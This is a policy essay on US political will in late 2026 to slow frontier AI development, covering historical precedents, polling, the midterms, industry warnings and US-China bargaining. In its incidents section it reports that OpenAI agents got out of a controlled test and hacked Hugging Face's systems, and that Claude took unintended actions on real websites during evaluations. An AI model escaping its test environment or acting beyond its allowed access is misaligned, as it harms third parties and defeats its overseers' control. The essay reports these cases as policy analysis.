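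Incidents come closer to making drastic measures politically possible. Amazon's report on Fable led to binding restrictions, but officials afterward wanted early access, testing and better filters for models that can hack. *AI risks are here*, Bracy's article for a privacy professionals' association, describes talk of a "regulatory spring" as policymakers turn to concrete risks, especially in cybersecurity. Such rules could grow into limits on training, or they could stop at cybersecurity, because companies can argue that defenders need the most capable AI too.

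Warnings from insiders are the most direct route, since insiders can name both the danger and the remedy. In their open letter, employees of frontier companies asked for most of the elements of a governed plan. But the letter had no victims or sudden event behind it, and it came from an industry that many people distrust. Signé cites research describing large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote particular problems, offer their own products as solutions and pay for the lobbying. Voters who see the letter this way may suspect a trick to keep competitors out, while others may believe it completely and conclude that the government should take over the companies.

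Officials also learn about AI by using it. Kingdon counted a policymaker's personal experience among the things that can push a problem onto the agenda. So far, that experience mostly gives officials reason to want more AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a mid-2026 essay that favors a halt to frontier development, discusses Maven, a military system used by an estimated 80,000 US personnel. Language models have made its targeting about five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from earlier image-recognition models, and skeptical operators reportedly come to accept it as they work with it. An official with that experience might want the government to control AI so that the US can use it to beat its rivals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, calls this possibility a US National Project in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and considers it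 unacceptably dangerous. A frightening classified demonstration could push the same officials toward limiting AI, especially if it showed an AI disobeying its operators.

### Three tests

The US response to COVID-19, the control of nuclear weapons and the protection of the ozone layer all involved measures that had seemed out of reach. The time between alarm and action ranged from weeks to decades.

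| Case | Alarm | Action | Time between | Was a proposal ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United States | China reports a cluster of infections, December 31, 2019 | First relief law, March 6, 2020; $2 trillion law, March 27 | 9 and 12 weeks | For relief, largely; for prevention, Congress passed nothing |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Partial test ban, August 1963; first limits on US and Soviet missiles, May 1972 | 18 and nearly 27 years | Yes, from 1946, but Moscow rejected it |
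| Ozone layer | Two chemists publish their hypothesis, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | Yes, by the mid-1980s |

The response to COVID-19 shows how fast American government can move. California ordered its residents to stay home on March 19, 2020, and most states did the same within three weeks. The Senate passed a $2 trillion relief bill by 96 votes to 0. Much of this was possible because governors already had public health powers, and Congress already had programs for unemployment benefits and small-business loans that it could enlarge. Congress even put the relief text into an existing bill, introduced in January 2019 on a different subject.

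DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the eleven COVID-19 laws Congress passed between March and mid-August 2020 changed policies or institutions to prevent another pandemic. The laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programs. The study ends in 2020, so it doesn't cover what Congress learned later. But a governed plan is meant to prevent a disaster, and Congress left prevention out of its laws even when the virus had reached its own offices. The emergency measures were also temporary, and most people expected them to end soon, whereas Plan A would last more than ten years.

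The nuclear case began with a proposal that closely resembled Plan A in spirit. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch presented an American version to the United Nations on June 14. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

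The problem was obvious and the detailed Baruch Plan was ready within a year, but Stalin had little reason to accept inspectors and a permanent second place when his own scientists were a few years from a bomb. It took the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to bring about the partial test ban, and the 1972 limits on missile launchers could be checked only because satellites could count them. By then the two countries had tens of thousands of warheads between them. The agreements were also far weaker than the Baruch Plan, since they restricted testing and launchers but left the weapons under national control.

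This is the most discouraging of the three precedents for Plan A, because it is the only one in which rival powers had to give up a military advantage. The comparison isn't exact. China already has advanced AI and is perhaps six months behind, so a deal today would not require it to abandon the technology before catching up. However, the world survived a 27-year wait for limits on missiles, and the AI Futures Project expects to have far less time than that.

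The Montreal Protocol went better, though it took longer than people tend to remember. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but industry fought further rules for years. In March 1985, governments signed a framework treaty that contained no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol followed 28 months later. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out completely.

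The ozone hole made the problem vivid, but negotiators already had a treaty, an organization to run the talks and a decade of research when scientists discovered it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. Companies had also changed sides. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. It expected to be able to make substitutes, and American companies feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only them. That history supports Kokotajlo's second thoughts about his scenario, since rules at home gave a powerful industry a reason to want rules abroad. But AI companies have no substitute to sell, and a cap on training would limit their main product, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's qualified support for pacing is less dependable than DuPont's support for CFC limits.

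### Whether to wait for a warning

Many people who worry about AI expect a *warning shot*, a disaster bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive, and some think nothing else will work. *Warning Shots*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that institutions respond to shocks rather than to forecasts alone, and cites Sputnik as an example. Within a year of the Soviet satellite's launch in October 1957, Congress passed a law putting large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The late reversals in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises are consistent with this view.

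Sputnik is a poor precedent for people who hope a shock will make governments slow down, because it set off a space race. An AI disaster could do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically models two developers in a race where the loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both developers whoever caused it, so the expected damage lowers the value of leading and the value of following equally, and it cancels out when a developer compares them. A warning that makes catastrophe look worse therefore does little to slow the race, and it speeds the race up if each side trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose Washington puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent if an American company wins and 20 percent if a Chinese one does. Washington would then have more reason to want the American company to win if it came to believe that a disaster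 would do more damage.

In the model, a warning can work if it is severe enough to make governments change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for the damage they cause. A verified deal between the two governments would change the incentives more thoroughly, because neither side would have to fear losing the race. But they would have to reach that deal while both were frightened, and the failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard that is.

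People may also misread the warning. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* tests several possible disasters against seven criteria, including whether the event would be sudden, whether people would blame AI, and whether they would turn against further development. An AI-assisted pandemic does badly on the last two. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might carry no sign of it. The chatbot developer's records could settle the question, but the company might have deleted them or might prefer to keep quiet. AI would probably also help to develop the vaccine, so the public could come out of the pandemic wanting more AI. Cyberattacks are easier to link to AI, but people may get used to them as they gradually get worse.

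Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, puts the objection more bluntly: "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone." Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, says an ambiguous disaster would lead to a confused argument about something else, and people would then worry less about the next one. Elmore thinks a warning works only if people immediately understand the danger at a gut level, so campaigners need to explain it beforehand.

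The warning might also come too late, or never. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system, and companies could respond that smarter AI would solve the problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) adds that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so, and may not be able to tell when they have lost it.

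A good deal of historical evidence supports the doubters. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties, on reporting accidents and helping the victims, but they did not adopt one on reactor safety until 1994. School shootings get enormous attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues observe, don't often lead to policy change. If Anyone Builds It points out that although a laboratory leak was one possible cause of the COVID-19 pandemic, risky experiments to make viruses more dangerous were still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025. The September 11 attacks led to better airport security, but also to the invasion of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had wanted to topple Iraq's government for years and used the opportunity.

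Disasters sometimes produce sensible laws. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, and the 1990 law that followed substantially changed how the country prevents and cleans up spills. *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, finds that responses to crises range from cosmetic gestures that hide inaction to much stricter standards. A ready-made idea has a large advantage after a crisis, whether or not it is a good one, as both Iraq and the oil spill illustrate.

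Governments have also acted on AI before it did visible harm. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* counts regulatory events and finds that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they rose from 0.15 to one per month. News coverage of AI was unusually positive at the time, and people were more amazed than alarmed. The count doesn't establish what caused the rise. The drawback of acting early was that most of the serious harms had not yet appeared, so legislators tried to regulate systems that did not exist yet, as Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* notes. The restrictions of June 2026 also came before any known disaster, but by then officials could point to a particular model and what it could do.

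Even if only a disaster will create enough political will, the argument for waiting is weak, because a government with no plan, no inspectors and no working relationship with Beijing would probably waste the opportunity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns of "shallow, local patches" after an emergency and proposes building an "off switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI if governments later decide to. The proposal's main weakness is that it needs some political will now, though much less than a halt does. Officials who doubt that AI could cause human extinction might still fund it as a defense against terrorism.

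## How much political will exists in late 2026

Even an off switch requires some political will, and the United States has more of it in late 2026 than a year earlier. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, voters rejected data centers in almost every place where they could vote on them, and the heads of three leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. But Congress has not limited training, and the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

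Political will is hard to measure because it belongs to people in power and concerns sacrifices that most of them have not yet had to make. Opinion polls show which way the public leans, but respondents give up nothing by answering. Elections are real choices, though every candidate also takes positions on many issues besides AI. A ballot measure isolates one issue, but usually in a single town or county. Company leaders and their staff know more than voters do, and their statements are most informative when they have something to lose by making them. The closest thing to a direct test is what officials do after an incident.

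### What Americans tell pollsters

The size of the majority for slowing AI down depends on how the question is worded. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 percent of adults said a slowdown would be good, 13 percent said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 77 percent in favor of slowing or stopping, but one of its four options was to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". That wording probably raised the total, since few people object to evaluating safety. A survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked only whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and nearly two-thirds said too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is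 developing too fast*).

Regulation is at least as popular. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, but its results are close to those of a second Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken in early October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the Reuters/Ipsos poll's main finding, and 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, breaks the results down by party.

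| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Lange | 1,277 adults, online, ending September 20 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | – |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, September 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September 24–27 | What should AI companies do about the pace? | 30% stop for now, 47% slow down | – |
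| Quinnipiac University Poll | the same | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down? | 86% support, 9% oppose | – |
| Navigator Research | national survey, early October | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less | Democrats 74%, independents 56%, Republicans 61% more |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 | registered voters, September 30 to October 5 | Stricter government regulation of AI? | majority support | Democrats 80%, Republicans 61% |

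Majorities of both parties lean the same way, which is unusual for a question about regulating business. The Republican majorities are smaller, and Republicans care more than Democrats about growth and competition with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults think the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers.

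Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of respondents trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither, while 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. A politician from either party could still become the one most associated with the issue.

These polls are much weaker evidence of what people would give up. The Quinnipiac question on safety standards mentions slower development as a downside, but that is hardly a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. None of the questions in the table mentions a falling stock market, a six-month halt to training or Chinese inspectors in American data centers. Support for Plan A would probably be lower if pollsters described it in full.

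The public's fears also differ from the fears behind the plan. Quinnipiac found 73 percent of respondents at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. People more worried about misuse might be satisfied with rules against it, which don't require slower training. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public wants to slow AI down rather than stop it and hopes it will bring scientific advances.

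On China, the pollsters mostly asked about competition, but someone can want to stay ahead of China and still accept an agreement that holds both countries back. The closest evidence on international control is discouraging. Navigator let people pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 21 percent picked an international organization, the same share that picked AI companies. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, which suits Plan A fairly well because it relies on outside researchers rather than a world regulator.

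### Attention has grown faster than agreement

Public opinion was already unfavorable to AI and has become only slightly more so. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a change within the margin of error. In Navigator's polling, the majority favoring more regulation grew by six points in ten months.

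Attention to AI has changed much more. In December 2025, 7 percent of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. The share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, about level with crime and taxes. Inflation was still far ahead at 61 percent, followed by jobs and the economy at 44 percent.

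This measure, which researchers call *salience*, is even more sensitive to wording than approval is. When a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue as their most important, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026). Yet in an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be right, because voters care about AI along with many other things and will say so if a pollster brings it up. Even Kokotajlo said in October that AI was not most Americans' top concern and should not be, 商傳媒 reports.

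AI now gets enough attention for Congress to pass a law on it, as Congress regularly does on crime and taxes. It would need much more attention before members voted for a law that might slow the economy.

Wider use of AI may not bring more attention or anxiety. In Navigator's survey, 58 percent of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 26 percent of frequent users. Familiarity may reduce anxiety, or hopeful people may just use AI more. There is less reason to expect familiarity to end the demand for regulation, because 62 percent of frequent users also wanted more of it.

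### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to an early count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), and gained more than 40 House seats, according to Gage. Campaigns talked about AI more than ever before, but mainly about data centers.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) recounts that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina against Darline Graham, nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according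 to a count quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Some Republicans also ran against AI expansion.

Most early analyses agree that AI decided few of these races. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) calls much the same view uncontroversial. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Newsroom America summarizes a middle view from the technology journalist Casey Newton, who lists prices, the conflict with Iran, corruption and the administration's closeness to the technology industry as reasons to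 punish Republicans.

By Gage's count, groups devoted to AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, with $44.4 million coming from the side that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry side. The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace state rules. Its money comes largely from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It lost all three competitive races it chose, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and won mostly in safe seats.

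On the other side, the groups Gage calls AI populists want to make the industry's money a political liability. They claim eleven wins in eleven attempts, but that counts Husted twice because two groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people they beat were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, is a Los Angeles Democrat, and his defeat is the only one the national swing can't explain.

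The best comparison is among candidates backed by Public First, a network that wants binding safety rules and supports both parties. All four of the Democrats Gage lists won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If a strong position on AI safety had moved many votes, those Republicans should have done better than most others in their party. In one Florida district, the industry network's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Party mattered far more than AI money in these contests, including those the industry lost.

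Members of Congress may still conclude that voters punish allies of the AI companies, and those who do will act on that belief whether or not it is true. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's campaign groups less after such a poor election night. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

Ballot measures are much clearer evidence because voters answer a single question. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes fit the earlier polling. In the spring, Gallup found that seven in ten adults opposed an AI data center near them, 48 percent strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, according to Claims Journal's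 *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

Local opposition on this scale could slow AI without anyone planning a slowdown. Hashim reports that, the day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity. But voters who have kept a data center out of their county have what they wanted, and no further reason to demand a cap on training or a deal with Beijing.

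### Warnings from inside the companies

The open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, which encouraged Kokotajlo, began the year's main series of warnings. It had 1,134 signatures in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signers asked the government to help build tools for pacing automated AI research, a smaller request than slowing the research now.

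In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. About a week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal work and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk of xAI agreed too. President Trump dismissed the idea within days.

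Company leaders had rarely, if ever, asked so openly for limits on their own main activity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news. But the appeal's practical meaning was unclear. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), by two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that the companies had no agreed definition of a paced company. Such a company might limit what its models can do, how much compute it uses for research, or how it divides resources between old and new models. Someone would then have to check compliance, and the government would have to bind any company that refused to join.

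By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so these departures are good evidence that the people who left were sincere. They are weaker evidence of what the remaining staff think, since the people who leave are likely to be the most worried.

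Anthropic finally made a measurable sacrifice on November 30, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

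The delay is costly because Anthropic needs investors to believe in its next model. The company had filed in October to sell shares to the public, and Hashim and colleagues report that it had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

However, the delay does very little to reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, around 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The effect is probably so small largely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and the decision binds no other company. Gaining one year would take well over a hundred such delays, and Plan A aims to gain several years.

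The warnings may do more good in Washington than in the labs. In 2025, a president who wanted a governed plan would have expected the whole industry to fight it, but several of the largest companies have since asked for something similar. Not every developer agrees, however, and Anton Leicht observes that if one major company refused, nearly as much risk could remain as before. The public can't be relied on to heed the warnings either, since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

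### What happened after the incidents

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Neither company knew at first. The incident was close to the escapes that change presidents' minds in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, although people could still stop the agents.

Public attention rose after the hack, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the rise to the hack itself. Navigator's figure had reached only 11 percent by August, then nearly doubled over the next two months, when the first resignation and the chief executives' appeal were in the news. Those warnings may have influenced people more than the hack did, or people may have found them believable because of it.

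Federal policy changed only slightly. On September 29, after a White House lunch, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including independent safety assessments and tighter internal controls. The agreement set no consequences for companies that ignored it. The Federal Trade Commission also investigated AI companies and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). That investigation has legal force, but it concerns consumer protection and does not limit training.

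On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. The company judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Any effect on public opinion is unknown, because the autumn's main national polls on AI finished interviewing people before the disclosure.

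The autumn rise in cyberattacks affected many more organizations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The British agency also said the attacks were not novel and good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. If so, the natural response is better security, and so far governments have mainly issued warnings and advice. It is too early to tell whether the attacks will change opinion.

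The strongest federal action of the year, the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, came before any of these events. Officials could act within days because they already had a legal tool. The Hugging Face attack made a more dramatic story, but nobody had prepared a tool for cases where a developer loses control of its agents.

### Jobs

Voters are more convinced than economists that AI is destroying jobs. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for competition from foreign workers, 73 percent for big companies and 60 percent for illegal immigration.

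The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

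AI can't have caused all of this. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old and could not do most office jobs, so something else must have started the decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are obvious candidates. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check. AI could well account for a growing part of the gap since then, as models have become able to do whole tasks on their own, but the totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

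Call centers are a better test because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline followed more than ten years of growth and started in rich countries at about the time chatbots spread. But the Philippine industry says its contact center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

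The form of the losses also matters politically. A factory closure angers many people in one town at once, and their representative in Congress has to respond. Slower hiring spreads the damage among graduates in every state, who can't know which job they would have had or whether they lost it to AI. This may help explain why such widespread fear has not yet produced a law. If a few large employers made mass layoffs and openly gave AI as the reason, the political effect would be much greater.

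### What stands in the way

The AI industry has a lot of money to spend on politics, but it no longer all goes to one side. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so one AI company funds much of the campaign for binding rules, while people at OpenAI and its investors fund much of the campaign against them. This split helps supporters of a governed plan, but it also makes them depend on a company with commercial interests. Anthropic could favor rules for frontier models and still oppose a long halt. Heavy spending also doesn't guarantee results. According to Newsroom America, Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections and got almost nothing in return.

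Dependence on AI investment is probably the greater obstacle. Data center construction is boosting the economy, and President Trump has made AI central to his promises of investment and jobs. Analysts expected AI spending to stay strong in 2027 even after the Democratic victory (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). A cap on training would threaten that spending, because investors are paying for future models as well as present ones. If share prices then fell, voters who rank inflation and jobs far above AI would blame the politicians who imposed the cap.

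The same dependence could also make limits easier to impose. Navigator found that 35 percent of Americans put AI's economic effects, including an AI stock bubble and a possible crash, among their top two concerns about it. If the market fell on its own, the industry would lose money and influence, and a president could limit training without being blamed for the crash. But people struggling in a weak economy might want the data centers back.

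Fear of losing to China has more influence on officials than on voters. In a Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, but respondents did not have to choose between speed and safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that did require a choice, 73 percent preferred developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as highly important, well below the share who said the same of keeping AI under human control. The question left out what China might do with a lead, which an opponent of the plan would focus on almost entirely.

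The Chinese government has so far helped opponents of a slowdown. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering", which American officials can cite as proof that a slowdown would be one-sided. Scott Singer attributes the ministry's response partly to China's resistance to any American attempt to contain its economic growth. He thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

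## What to ask for first

As long as Beijing dismisses a slowdown, American politicians have an excuse to refuse one too. Supporters of a governed plan therefore have to decide whether to ask first for rules at home or for a deal with China. They also have to decide how much to ask for. A few modest measures might pass soon, while Plan A or a complete halt would need far more political will.

### Rules at home or a deal with China

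The case for starting with a deal is that the United States should not hold its companies back unless China does the same. President Trump voiced the underlying fear in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Plan A was designed with this objection in mind. In Scott Alexander's story on Astral Codex Ten, analysts keep warning the president that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous strategic advantage, so the president proposes joint rules.

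Kokotajlo changed his mind about this order after hearing from several critics. One was Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks domestic concerns may influence each country's AI policy more than the race does. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scenario was "too DC-brained". It assumed that Americans would not regulate AI until China did, although much of the public wants regulation whatever other countries do.

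He also thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted burdensome limits. If American companies are still racing at full speed, a president at a summit would be asking for something the United States has not tried. Domestic rules would also help immediately, while talks may run out of time. Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The deal in the scenario comes in 2029, so a breakthrough could arrive while diplomats are still arguing about inspections.

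Kokotajlo would have the United States open talks with China as soon as the American rules took effect, and he imagines settling China's matching limits in about four weeks. That is extremely optimistic, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for two and a half years before agreeing on their first missile limits.

In his August interview with Lawfare, he added that domestic rules would be easier to pass than China hawks believe, because the demand for them doesn't depend on China. The autumn polls support this. Leicht and Singer also turn to other countries last, after the US government has made a standard for slower development binding.

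The main weakness of this approach is that it gives away bargaining power. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal once its leaders realize they are losing the race, and an American slowdown would delay that realization. China would also get part of what it wanted without promising anything. Congress could reduce the problem by writing limits that loosen after a fixed period unless China adopts similar ones, though that would give American AI companies a reason to hope talks with China fail.

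### Would slowing American companies slow China?

Kokotajlo argues that slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI, because Chinese developers benefit so much from American ones' work. Some of that benefit comes from public information. For example, everyone could see Anthropic invest heavily in coding agents, and others followed when that investment began to show results. Chinese developers also benefit from leaks and distillation, and Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an analysis that also ties China's advances to the pace of American progress. A commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon describes the Chinese strategy as "fast-follow", which means copying the leaders' models and trying to win on applications and hardware.

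How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress is copied. Suppose China is six months behind and a new rule halves the speed of American progress. If Chinese companies copied everything, they would slow by half too and stay behind. If they copied nothing, they would catch up in a year. If half their progress came from copying, they would catch up in about two years. Nobody has a reliable public estimate of the real share.

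Even a company that copied everything would have to start making its own discoveries once it caught up, and Chinese companies have fewer chips for that research. An American slowdown would therefore probably produce a near tie before China could take the lead. Kokotajlo can accept a near tie, since Plan A deliberately lets other countries catch up, but someone who thinks the United States must stay clearly ahead would see it as a defeat.

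Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues, more reassuringly, that safety rules affect the race so little that it's unclear which side they help. The discussion at Strange Loop Canon mentions a slowdown of 1 or 2 percent. That figure may be about right for safety tests and reporting requirements, but supporters of a rule that cuts American progress by a quarter or a half can't use the same argument.

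### Is there a bargain both capitals would accept?

Plan A would give China access to American research, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that these are the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping a deal, but they can't make either government accept terms it opposes.

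Kokotajlo answers that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. The scenario even locks in part of that lead, and he is open to changing the terms if Americans find them too generous. But China may refuse to accept a permanent American advantage in chips. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get limits on both sides.

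Threats could backfire. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed already see both American calls to slow down and American calls to keep going as ways of containing China. They were reacting to an appeal by company executives that required no sacrifice from the United States. Open threats would be much easier to dismiss as containment than that appeal, while binding American limits would be harder.

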